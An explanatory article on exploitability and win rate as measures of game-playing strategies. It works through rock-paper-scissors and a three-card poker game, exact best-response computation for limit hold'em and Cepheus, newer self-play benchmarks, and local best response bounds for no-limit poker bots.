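# Exploitability and win rate as measures of learned game strategies

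## What win rate and exploitability measure

Exploitability and win rate both measure how well a strategy plays a competitive game. Win rate is the share of games the strategy wins against a stated set of opponents. Exploitability is how much worse the strategy does than perfect play against the opponent best able to beat it. Artificial intelligence researchers use both to score game-playing programs, including those that learn by playing against copies of themselves. The two measures can rank the same programs in opposite orders.

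*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, a paper on poker programs by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, describes two ways to evaluate a strategy. One is to play it against other strategies in a tournament, and the other is to compute how badly it does in the worst case. Tournaments were by far the more common method in AI. A tournament always produces a winner, the paper notes, but the meaning of the win can be unclear because the results may be noisy or intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No single ranking fits intransitive results.

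### Strategies, best responses and the value of a game

A strategy, or policy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in every situation a player can distinguish. A poker player holding a queen cannot tell whether the opponent's hidden card is a jack or a king, so the strategy has to treat both cases alike. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the poker variant that Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) studied in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, has about 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points that a player can distinguish, and a complete strategy needs a set of probabilities for each one. In rock-paper-scissors, a safe strategy has to randomise, because any fixed throw loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

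A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a two-player game, a best response to a fixed strategy is a reply that earns the most against it on average, and at least one such reply exists. Against a player who always throws rock, the best response is to throw paper every time. A best response to one opponent may do badly against others. Always throwing paper, for example, loses every round to a player who always throws scissors.

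A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games it comes with a guarantee, which rests on the minimax theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, state it as

$$v_1 = \max_{s_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) = \min_{s_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,s_2)$$

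where $u_1$ is player 1's average payoff when the players use strategies $s_1$ and $s_2$. In words, the most that player 1 can secure against the worst possible opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. The number $v_1$ is the game value for player 1, and the value for player 2 is $-v_1$. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game value on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players the guarantee loses much of its force, which is why *Student of Games* (2021), on a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, keeps to the two-player zero-sum case.

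A game's value need not be zero, because one seat may be better than the other. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, estimated the value of several games in which a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In a version of liar's dice, the first player's value is about 0.018. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, it is about 0.667. In 3×3 Dark Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a small board without seeing the other's pieces, it is 1, which means the first player can always win. Bowling and colleagues proved that hold'em favours the dealer.

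### The exploitability formula

The exploitability of a strategy is the game value minus the payoff of the strategy against its best response:

$$E(s) = v - \min_{o} u(s,o)$$

Here $o$ ranges over every opposing strategy that the rules allow. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero when $s$ guarantees the game value. Subtracting the game value ensures that a strategy is not rated as weak just because its seat is weak. For example, the second player in 3×3 Dark Hex loses every game against perfect play, so the value of that seat is −1. No payoff can be lower, so every strategy for that seat has an exploitability of zero, even one that moves at random.

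The formula needs the game value, and in a large game nobody knows it. Johanson and colleagues get round this by scoring the agent in both seats. Poker players swap positions after each hand anyway, so a poker program already needs one strategy for each seat, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $b_2$ be the best response to $s_1$, and $b_1$ the best response to $s_2$. The average over the two seats is

$$E(s_1,s_2)=\frac{[v_1-u_1(s_1,b_2)]+[v_2-u_2(b_1,s_2)]}{2}=\frac{u_2(s_1,b_2)+u_1(b_1,s_2)}{2}$$

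The values cancel because $v_2=-v_1$, and the remaining signs flip because one player's loss is the other's gain. The result is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. It can be calculated from two best responses without solving the game first.

Many papers report NashConv, a measure closely related to exploitability. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs add up to zero, as *RSD-Poker* (2026) points out, so NashConv equals the numerator of the last fraction and is exactly twice the exploitability.

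A poker program that always folds loses its forced bet on every hand. That bet is one big blind, the unit of stakes, in one seat and half a big blind in the other, so the program's average loss, and therefore its exploitability, is 0.75 big blinds per game. Poker researchers usually report this in thousandths of a big blind per game (mb/g), as 750 mb/g. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) lists the same strategy at 1.50 big blinds because its table gives NashConv, which adds the losses from the two seats instead of averaging them.

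Papers define exploitability differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games, divides NashConv by the number of players to get exploitability, and so do Timbers and colleagues. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the undivided sum and note that it is called exploitability in the two-player setting. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also calls the undivided sum exploitability. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the largest gain available to any one player. A reproduction study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), found both exploitability and NashConv in the original papers and used exploitability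 for its own results. Two published figures may therefore differ by a factor of two only because their definitions differ.

If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the players' payoffs sum to 1 instead of 0, so the *OpenSpiel* formula for exploitability subtracts 1 before halving.

### A worked case: rock-paper-scissors

In this example of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 for both players. One player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

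Against an opponent who always throws scissors, this player's rock wins half the rounds and paper loses a quarter of them, for an average of +0.25. Against always-rock, the wins with paper and the losses with scissors cancel, and the average is 0. Against always-paper, scissors wins a quarter of the rounds and rock loses half, for an average of −0.25. An opponent who mixes throws gets a weighted average of these three results, so always-paper is the best response and the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A player who throws all three with equal probability averages 0 against every opponent and has an exploitability of 0.

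Suppose we score the two players against a pool of opponents, half of whom always throw scissors and half always rock. The rock-heavy player averages +0.125 and the uniform player averages 0. The table also includes a player who always throws rock.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Pool average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
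| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.125 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | 1 |

The two right-hand columns put the strategies in opposite orders. Always-rock is the best possible choice against this pool and the most exploitable strategy in the game, and the pool cannot expose it because nobody there throws paper. Win rates give the same order as the averages: always-rock wins 50% of its rounds, the rock-heavy player 37.5% and the uniform player a third. (Ties need a convention of their own. *RSD-Poker* counts a tie as half a win, which would put the rock-heavy player at 56.25% and the uniform player at 50%.)

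If paper players replace the scissors players in the pool, the rock-heavy player's average payoff drops from +0.125 to −0.125. In general, this average is the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players, divided by four, so the makeup of the pool determines whether the strategy looks better or worse than uniform play. The strategy's exploitability is 0.25 regardless of the pool.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison with a less contrived pool of 43 programs, mostly entries to competitions from the early 2000s, playing matches of 1,000 throws. The programs can remember earlier throws, so a good one can detect and exploit patterns in an opponent's play. Always-rock averaged about −610 points a match, random play averaged 0, and a program called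 Greenberg averaged +288. No program in the pool beat Greenberg by more than about 4 points a match.

That last figure is a worst case over only a chosen set of 43 opponents. The average worst loss within that set was 316 points, and it rose to 420 when Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately. They argue that neither the average result nor the worst case is generally sufficient alone, and they rank the programs by subtracting one from the other.

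### An average and a maximum

Win rate is an average over a chosen set of opponents, while exploitability is the largest shortfall that any opponent can inflict. If $q(o)$ is the share of games that strategy $s$ plays against opponent $o$, and $u(s,o)$ is its average payoff in those games, then its overall average payoff is $\sum_o q(o)\,u(s,o)$. Win rate is the same sum with a win counted as 1 and every other result as 0, so it depends on the evaluator's choice of $q$, whereas exploitability does not.

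A strategy's average payoff against a pool of opponents cannot be lower than its lowest payoff against any opponent in that pool. So a strategy with an exploitability of 0.25 will average no worse than 0.25 below the game value against any pool. But a high average against one pool does not limit how exploitable a strategy can be, as always-rock shows. A low average is more informative, since a strategy that averages 0.1 below the game value against some pool must have an exploitability of at least 0.1.

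Rudolph and colleagues give the usual argument for preferring the worst case to the average. Maximising an average requires knowing which opponents will turn up and how often. Finding that out may take a great deal of effort, and there may be no stable distribution of opponents to find.

Exploitability measures only the worst case and ignores how hard that case is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better. The problem is worst in games that end in a plain win or loss. Poker losses vary in size, so exploitability can at least distinguish a program that loses a few chips from one that loses many.

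Poker suited the worst-case measure for other reasons. Bowling and colleagues write that Émile Borel and von Neumann did their founding work in game theory partly to find a mathematical rationale for bluffing in poker. Two-player limit hold'em is also zero-sum and just small enough for an exact best-response calculation.

Exploitability also gave researchers a fixed target. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so even after that many hands, the results could not reliably distinguish a strategy with an exploitability under 1 mb/g from a perfect one. They therefore used 1 mb/g as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. Win rate doesn't provide a similar threshold because it depends on the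 opponents.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. The program makes about 20,000 decisions in a game and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions each time, whereas chess, by the paper's figures, lasts about 80 moves with some 35 options at each. An exact best response could not be computed for a game this large. The project did not need one either, because its stated goal was to maximise the probability of beating professional human players, and games against humans measure that directly. DeepMind's StarCraft researchers likewise reported results against people.

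Some recent work uses both measures. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for two small poker games. For larger games, it trains an opponent to beat the finished strategy and adds head-to-head matches. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write game-playing programs and needed a score to select them by. They warn that a fixed set of opponents risks producing programs fitted to those opponents' flaws, so they replaced each opponent with the current champion once the candidates stopped improving against that opponent.

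## Computing exploitability exactly

To measure exploitability exactly, a program computes the best response to the strategy being tested and records how much that response wins. This is much easier than finding an equilibrium because the tested strategy is fixed. Its choices can be treated as chance events, like the shuffling of cards, which leaves only one player to optimise. The program needs a single pass through the game, whereas equilibrium solvers typically need hundreds or thousands.

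### The best-response algorithm

In chess, a best responder could pick the best move in each position separately. In poker, the responder has to choose one action for each *information set*, a group of game states that the player cannot tell apart. Johanson and colleagues describe the standard algorithm as a walk through the responder's information sets:

1. At the start, give each hand that the opponent might hold its probability under the deal.
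2. On the way down the game tree, multiply these numbers by the probability that the tested strategy takes each action. The products are called *reach probabilities*. They give the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to a particular state, provided the responder plays towards it.
3. At each ending, multiply the responder's payoff in every possible state by that state's reach probability, and add up the results.
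4. On the way back up, keep the value of the best action wherever the responder acts. Wherever the opponent or chance acts, add the values of the branches.

If $r(h)$ is the reach probability of state $h$ and $u(h)$ is the responder's payoff there, the value of an information set $I$ at the end of the game is

$$V(I)=\sum_{h\in I} r(h)\,u(h)$$

and its value at one of the responder's own decisions is $V(I)=\max_a V(I,a)$, where $a$ ranges over the legal actions. The reach probabilities within an information set need not add up to 1. Rescaling them would multiply the value of every action by the same factor, so the best action would stay the same.

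The value returned at the root of the tree is the best response's average payoff, and the actions kept during the walk make up the best response. Running the walk once for each player gives the two payoffs in the exploitability formula.

### A three-card game worked by hand

A very small poker game shows the whole calculation. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. Each player antes 1 and receives one card. Player 1 then checks or bets 1. After a check, the higher card wins the antes. After a bet, player 2 either folds or calls by adding 1, and after a call the higher card wins. Player 1 therefore gains or loses 1 after a check, gains or loses 2 after a call, and gains 1 after a fold.

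The online mathematics magazine Plus gives the solution. Player 1 bets every ace, checks every king, and bluffs with a third of queens. Player 2 calls with every ace and a third of kings, and folds every queen.

To check this, let $q$ be the probability that player 1 bluffs with a queen, and let $c$ be the probability that player 2 calls with a king. The six possible deals are equally likely.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Play | Player 1's average result |
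|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | Bet, called with probability $c$ | $1+c$ |
| A | Q | Bet, fold | $1$ |
| K | A | Check | $-1$ |
| K | Q | Check | $1$ |
| Q | A | Bluff with probability $q$, always called | $-1-q$ |
| Q | K | Bluff with probability $q$, called with probability $c$ | $-1+2q-3qc$ |

Adding the last column and dividing by six gives player 1's average payoff:

$$u_1=\frac{q+c-3qc}{6}$$

Player 1 earns 1/18 however often player 2 calls with a king if $q=1/3$, because the terms in $c$ cancel, and however often player 1 bluffs with a queen if $c=1/3$, because the terms in $q$ cancel. Neither player gains by changing their other choices. Calling with a queen loses 2 instead of 1, since the queen beats nothing. Betting a king loses an extra 1 to the ace and wins nothing extra against the queen, which player 2 folds. The game value for player 1 is therefore 1/18, which agrees with the figure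 in *Plus* of about 5.5p a hand.

Now suppose player 2 always folds the king. The best-response walk from player 1's seat starts with a weight of 1/6 on each combination of cards. If player 1 holds a queen and bets, the ace's weight goes to the "call" branch and the king's to the "fold" branch. The bet is then worth $(1/6)(-2)+(1/6)(+1)=-1/6$. Checking loses to both cards and is worth $-2/6$, so the responder bluffs. The same sums for all three cards are:

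| Player 1's card | Value of checking | Value of betting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1/6+1/6=2/6$ | $1/6+1/6=2/6$ | Either |
| K | $-1/6+1/6=0$ | $-2/6+1/6=-1/6$ | Check |
| Q | $-1/6-1/6=-2/6$ | $-2/6+1/6=-1/6$ | Bet |

The best values add up to $2/6+0-1/6=1/6$. Player 2 loses 1/6 per game to this opponent, whereas an equilibrium strategy would lose 1/18. The exploitability of always folding the king is therefore $1/6-1/18=1/9$.

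If player 1 never bluffs, $q=0$ and the payoff formula reduces to $c/6$. A player who always folds the king loses nothing, while the equilibrium player loses 1/18 by sometimes calling with a king when player 1 bets only with an ace. So the exploitable strategy does better against this opponent.

The best response is itself exploitable. If player 1 bluffs with every queen, they earn $(1-2c)/6$, which falls to −1/6 when player 2 calls with every king. That is 2/9 below the game value, so the best response is twice as exploitable as the strategy it was built to beat.

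### Four accelerations for limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states in two-player limit hold'em (Bowling and colleagues count 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup>). At three billion states per second, visiting every state in the larger count once would take about ten years. Johanson and colleagues made four changes to this traversal, none of which involves an approximation.

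The largest speedup came from reusing reach probabilities. The standard walk recalculates them for each hand the responder might hold, even though the opponent cannot see that hand and so the probabilities are the same for all of them. Johanson and colleagues instead walked through the *public tree*, which contains only what an onlooker would see: the bets and the shared cards. At each point, their program passes down a list of the opponent's reach probabilities and returns a list of values, one for each possible responder hand. The full tree of the three-card game has 18 endings, while its public tree has three. In hold'em, a player can have up to 1,326 different hands at one point in the public tree, so the program can look up the opponent's strategy once instead of 1,326 times. These lookups are slow when a strategy fills many gigabytes of disk. Johanson and colleagues estimated that the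 change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

They also found a quicker way to value the endings. When all five shared cards are on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. But a responder's result at showdown depends only on the total probability of weaker, equal and stronger opposing hands. After sorting the hands by strength, the program can update these totals as it moves up the list. To leave out opposing hands that contain either of the responder's own cards, it subtracts the hands containing the first card and those containing the second, then adds back the single hand containing both, which it has subtracted twice. This made evaluating the endings 7.7 times faster.

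Symmetry between the suits also reduces the computation. A two of hearts and a two of spades are equally good until later cards make one suit more useful. The program therefore examines one deal from each group of equivalent deals and weights it by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the tested strategy treats equivalent cards the same way.

Finally, Johanson and colleagues split the calculation at the start of the second betting round into 24,570 independent pieces. Each piece took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days, but running them in parallel on 72 processors took just over a day.

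Even with these savings, the method needs a fixed strategy that responds quickly. Bowling and colleagues give no exact figure for PsOpti4, a hold'em program from 2003, because it takes too long to choose its actions.

### What the first exact scores showed

Johanson and colleagues began with strategies that ignore their cards. Against a best response, always folding loses 750 mb/g, always calling loses 1,163, choosing between a call and a raise at random loses 2,407, and always raising loses 3,698. Any strategy that loses more than 750 mb/g to a best response would therefore have a better worst case if it folded every hand. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mb/g. The least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues tested, an entry in the 2010 computer poker competition, lost 135 mb/g to its best response.

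They doubted that a real opponent could win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. A best-response calculation uses that strategy, including the probability of each action in every situation.

The new method also let Johanson and colleagues test the usual way of building poker programs. Hold'em was too large for the equilibrium solvers of the time, so researchers grouped similar hands together, solved the smaller *abstract game* that resulted, and used its solution in the real game. They expected finer groupings to give less exploitable strategies, but in 2009 Waugh and colleagues found cases in a toy poker game where a finer grouping made the strategy much more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues scored more than three dozen hold'em strategies, using ten CPU-years in total. Within any one grouping technique, larger abstract games consistently gave less exploitable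 strategies, although the gains got smaller as the games grew.

Solving an abstract game more accurately can make a strategy more exploitable in the full game. Johanson and colleagues took two abstractions of equal size and measured the full-game exploitability of the strategies after different amounts of training. It fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily. They call this rise a form of overfitting, because exploitability within the abstract game used for training was still falling.

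This likely happens because the opponent in the abstract game must also treat grouped hands alike. A best responder in the full game can tell those hands apart, so it can exploit weaknesses that no opponent in the training game can reach. Without an exact score in the full game, the researchers would have seen only the falling curve.

For a 2008 match against professionals, the University of Alberta group trained some strategies in games with payoffs altered to favour aggressive play, for example by adding 7% to the winner's payoff. Johanson and colleagues expected these strategies to be more exploitable in the real game, but they were slightly less so. In a follow-up experiment, the equilibrium of one abstract game was exploitable for 267 mb/g, and a 7% bonus for the winner reduced this to 261. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may mask some of the errors that grouping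 introduces.

### Cepheus

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced a strategy for the unabstracted game of limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, uses a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which had become the most common solver among competition entrants. CFR plays a game against itself repeatedly. For every action in every information set, it keeps a running total of *regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It then favours the actions with the most positive regret. The two players' average strategies over all the rounds approach an equilibrium.

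Cepheus uses CFR+, a variant of CFR that never lets a regret total fall below zero. An action that looked poor early on can therefore return as soon as it proves useful, because it has no large negative total to offset first. CFR+ also updates the entire game tree in each round, whereas most CFR programs sample parts of it. The regret totals and the strategy would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, but Bowling and colleagues compressed them to less than 11. The calculation ran for 1,579 rounds on 200 computers over 68.5 days, using 900 core-years.

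The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mb/g, just under the 1 mb/g threshold for calling the game essentially solved. Bowling and colleagues confirmed the figure with the accelerated best-response method. They also used the method to choose between the strategy from the last round and the average strategy, which is the one CFR's theoretical guarantee covers. The average was more exploitable, so they discarded it.

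The same calculation proves that hold'em favours the dealer. The dealer's half of Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mb/g against any opponent, so the game is worth at least that much to the dealer. The other half holds every dealer to at most 89.7 mb/g, so the game cannot be worth more than that. The bounds are close because the pair's exploitability, which is half the gap between them, is only about 1 mb/g.

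The table lists the exact scores that Bowling and colleagues give for Cepheus and the University of Alberta's earlier programs.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 276 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 267 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 |
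| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 |

The 2009 program stands out because its makers solved an abstract game in separate fragments, a technique that doesn't guarantee low exploitability. The 2011 and 2012 entries suggest how much overfitting increased exploitability. Both used the same abstract game, but the 2012 entry used the CFR-BR algorithm, which searches that game for the strategy that is least exploitable in the real game. This reduced exploitability by about two-thirds, so most of the 2011 program's weakness came from its choice of strategy within the abstract game, and the rest came from the grouping of hands.

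### Five larger games for testing learned strategies

CFR stores a number for every action in every information set. In larger games, researchers often train neural networks by reinforcement learning instead. In the simplest approach, a *policy-gradient* method, the network plays against itself and is adjusted to make actions with good results more likely. Many researchers believed that this would fail in games with hidden information because the two sides might keep changing strategies in response to each other, as in rock-paper-scissors, without settling on a safe mixture. They therefore built more elaborate methods on game-theoretic ideas such as CFR. In fictitious play, for example, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Double oracle collects best responses and computes an equilibrium among them.

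Rudolph and colleagues suspected that no one had tested the simple methods fairly. Most papers with exact scores used tiny games, especially Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and 936 information sets. An agent in such a game meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn very precise probabilities for them, whereas in a large game it mostly faces situations it has never seen. Papers on larger games usually reported the results of matches between agents. These are hard to interpret when they are intransitive, and different papers used different opponents.

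In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues released software that computes exact exploitability for five games with about 6 million to 27 million information sets. The games are liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Dark Hex. A player who tries to use an occupied cell picks another one in the classical version and loses the turn in the "abrupt" version.

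The software represents each player's strategy as a list of probabilities for whole sequences of that player's actions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists and the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, player 1's average payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$. The software first computes $Ay$, which gives the payoff of each of player 1's sequences against the fixed opponent. It then works backwards through player 1's decisions, keeping the best action at each one. This is the same logic as the tree walk, in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. The matrix would be too large to store, so the software generates entries as it needs them.

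For liar's dice with two four-sided dice each, the new code found a best response in 0.45 seconds, compared with 527 seconds for OpenSpiel. With five-sided dice OpenSpiel ran out of memory, and the new code needed 11 seconds. (Anyone using the software should check its units. The formula in the paper's main text halves the sum of the two best-response payoffs, while the formula in the appendix on the software does not.)

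Rudolph and colleagues then compared seven learning algorithms. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three runs per setting, and reran the five best settings with ten new random seeds. That makes 5,250 runs for tuning and 1,750 for the final evaluation. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings usually scores well partly by luck.

The three generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with similar results. None of the methods representing fictitious play, double oracle and CFR outperformed them. PSRO, the double-oracle method, did especially badly. In both versions of Dark Hex, at least half of its 50 settings had the maximum exploitability of 1, meaning that a best response won every game from either seat. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

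These results are evidence that hidden-information games don't need specialised learning algorithms. They also suggest why earlier comparisons went wrong. Policy-gradient programs usually include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The best results came with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Someone who ran a policy-gradient baseline with the default settings would have seen it fail and blamed the method instead of the settings.

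Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are fairly similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist. They stopped all runs at 10 million steps, when exploitability was, according to preliminary experiments, still falling for every algorithm. The games may also favour simple methods. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this kind require little or no exploration, and it introduces longer games in which rewards are harder to find but exploitability is still quick to compute. The 2025 results show that plain policy-gradient methods can do well once tuned, but not whether they remain ahead in games where good lines of play are hard to discover.

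### New algorithms scored this way in 2026

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used three of the five games to test an improvement to policy-gradient training. The usual method judges an action partly by what happened later in the sampled game. Good players keep randomising in a hidden-information game, so their later choices add noise to this judgement even if the program's estimates of each position are perfect. Fan and Farina's algorithm, VRPO, removes much of this noise by averaging over the actions the players might have chosen later. It reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with every baseline in all three games, using around 5% more computing. The tuned baselines were also less exploitable than the agents in the 2025 comparison, which fits Rudolph and colleagues' warning that their own runs did not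 show each algorithm at its best.

Other researchers made exploitability the target of an automated search. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the code of equilibrium solvers over many generations. A system called AlphaEvolve ran each new program on four small games and favoured those that reached the lowest exploitability. One of the resulting algorithms, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, including the four used in the search. (Some of the games have three or four players, so a low score there carries a weaker guarantee.)

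Part of VAD-CFR's complexity was fitted to the four training games. The researchers stripped the program down to three components. On the training games, this simpler version was typically about six times as exploitable as the full one, but on the test games it was about a quarter less exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found similar overfitting in poker, though in their case a strategy was fitted to a simplified game rather than an algorithm to a small set of games. Computing exploitability exactly removes measurement noise, but it does not stop a search from overfitting to the games it is scored on.

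Exploitability can also be used to check programs that were selected by another measure. In their later search for general game-playing programs, Li and colleagues selected candidates by their results in play, then computed exploitability on three small games. One evolved component guessed an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Switching it on raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. A worst-case opponent can choose actions that make these guesses wrong.

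Exact scores are still usually computed in small games. *BluffJAX* (2026), which describes a software library of hidden-information games, uses Leduc poker and the smaller Kuhn poker to check its implementations. A neural-network version of CFR came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker within 100 rounds but struggled in Leduc, so success in the smallest games may be a poor guide to performance in slightly larger ones. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) compares variants of double oracle using a normalised form of half the NashConv. In liar's dice with one five-sided die per player, its new algorithm scored best, but its lead over one rival was within the variation between random seeds. Even when each finished strategy is measured exactly, the reliability of a comparison between two learning methods depends on how many times each one is run.

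*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) scores solvers on isolated parts of no-limit hold'em and plots exploitability down to around 10<sup>−12</sup> in some small games. Differences that small have no practical effect on play and are useful only for comparing how fast solvers converge.

Fan and Farina could compute exact exploitability for Dark Hex in reasonable time only on boards up to 3×3. For no-limit hold'em and the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, which has at least 10<sup>53</sup> information sets, they reported matches against existing programs instead.

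## Bounding exploitability in games too large to search

No-limit Texas hold'em uses the same cards and four betting rounds as limit hold'em, but players can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. At the Annual Computer Poker Competition, each player starts every game with 200 big blinds, and some decisions offer thousands of possible bets. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimate that this game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Limit hold'em has about 10<sup>14</sup>, and its exact best-response calculation took 76 CPU-days. The no-limit game is about 10<sup>146</sup> times larger, so the exact calculation would be infeasible even with a method a trillion times faster.

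### Any legal opponent gives a lower bound

Researchers can still measure how much a strategy loses to an opponent that they are able to build. Exploitability is the shortfall against the worst possible opponent, so no particular opponent $o'$ can cause a larger one:

$$E(s)=v-\min_{o}u(s,o)\;\ge\;v-u(s,o')$$

If the opponent plays half the games in each seat, the game values cancel as before, and the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. For example, if the opponent wins 500 mb/g, the strategy's exploitability is at least 500 mb/g. If the opponent loses, the bound is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

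The opponent must follow the rules, so it may have full access to the tested strategy, as a best response does, but not to the hidden cards. Its winnings are measured over a limited number of games, which gives the bound a margin of error. Within those limits, the opponent's reasoning can be arbitrarily crude.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling built an opponent of this kind for poker and called it *local best response* (LBR). It keeps a probability for every hand that the tested bot might hold. At the start of a game, all hands that do not contain LBR's own two cards are equally likely. When the bot takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$, LBR updates the probability $\pi(h)$ of each hand $h$ by Bayes' rule:

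$$\pi(h)\leftarrow\frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Here $\sigma(s,h,a)$ is the probability that the bot takes this action with hand $h$. Suppose the bot has one of two equally likely hands, and would bet 90% of the time with the first and 30% of the time with the second. After a bet, the first hand has a probability of 75%. LBR gets the values of $\sigma$ directly from the bot, so these probabilities are exact, and LBR never has to group similar hands.

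To choose its own action, LBR looks one step ahead. It allows for the possibility that the bot will fold in reply, and otherwise assumes that both players will check or call until the end of the game. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to call, and $w$ its chance of winning at showdown, averaged over the bot's possible hands and the shared cards still to come. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

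$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

For a bet or raise of $a$ chips, LBR also works out the probability $f$ that the bot folds. It then recalculates its chance of winning against the hands that stay in, which gives $w'$:

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\,]$$

LBR takes the option with the highest value and folds if none is above 0.

In the three-card game, for example, suppose LBR sits in the first seat with the queen, and player 2 folds every king. The pot is 2. Checking is worth 0, since the queen cannot win a showdown. If LBR bets 1, player 2 folds the king and calls with the ace, so $f=1/2$ and $w'=0$. The bet is worth $(1/2)(2)-(1/2)(1)=1/2$, so LBR bluffs, as the exact best response does.

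That game ends with player 2's reply, so one step of lookahead is enough. In hold'em, more betting often follows, and LBR's assumption that the players will only check and call is usually false. This can lead LBR to choose poor actions, but it cannot inflate the bound, because LBR's score is what it actually wins from the bot.

### The bots of 2016

The best no-limit bots of the time also relied on abstract games, which grouped hands and allowed only a handful of bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the bot translated it into the most similar bet in the abstract game. The top three bots in the 2016 competition were very close, and all their matches against each other were decided by less than 24 mb/g.

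Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third of these bots, Slumbot and Act1, along with the University of Alberta's Hyperborean entries from 2013 and 2014. They dealt 50,000 hands for each test and had LBR play both seats of every deal to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives LBR's winnings in mb/g under four settings.

| Bets LBR may consider | Rounds in which it chooses | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
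|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 1–4 | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized and all-in | 3–4 | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | 1–4 | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | 3–4 | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

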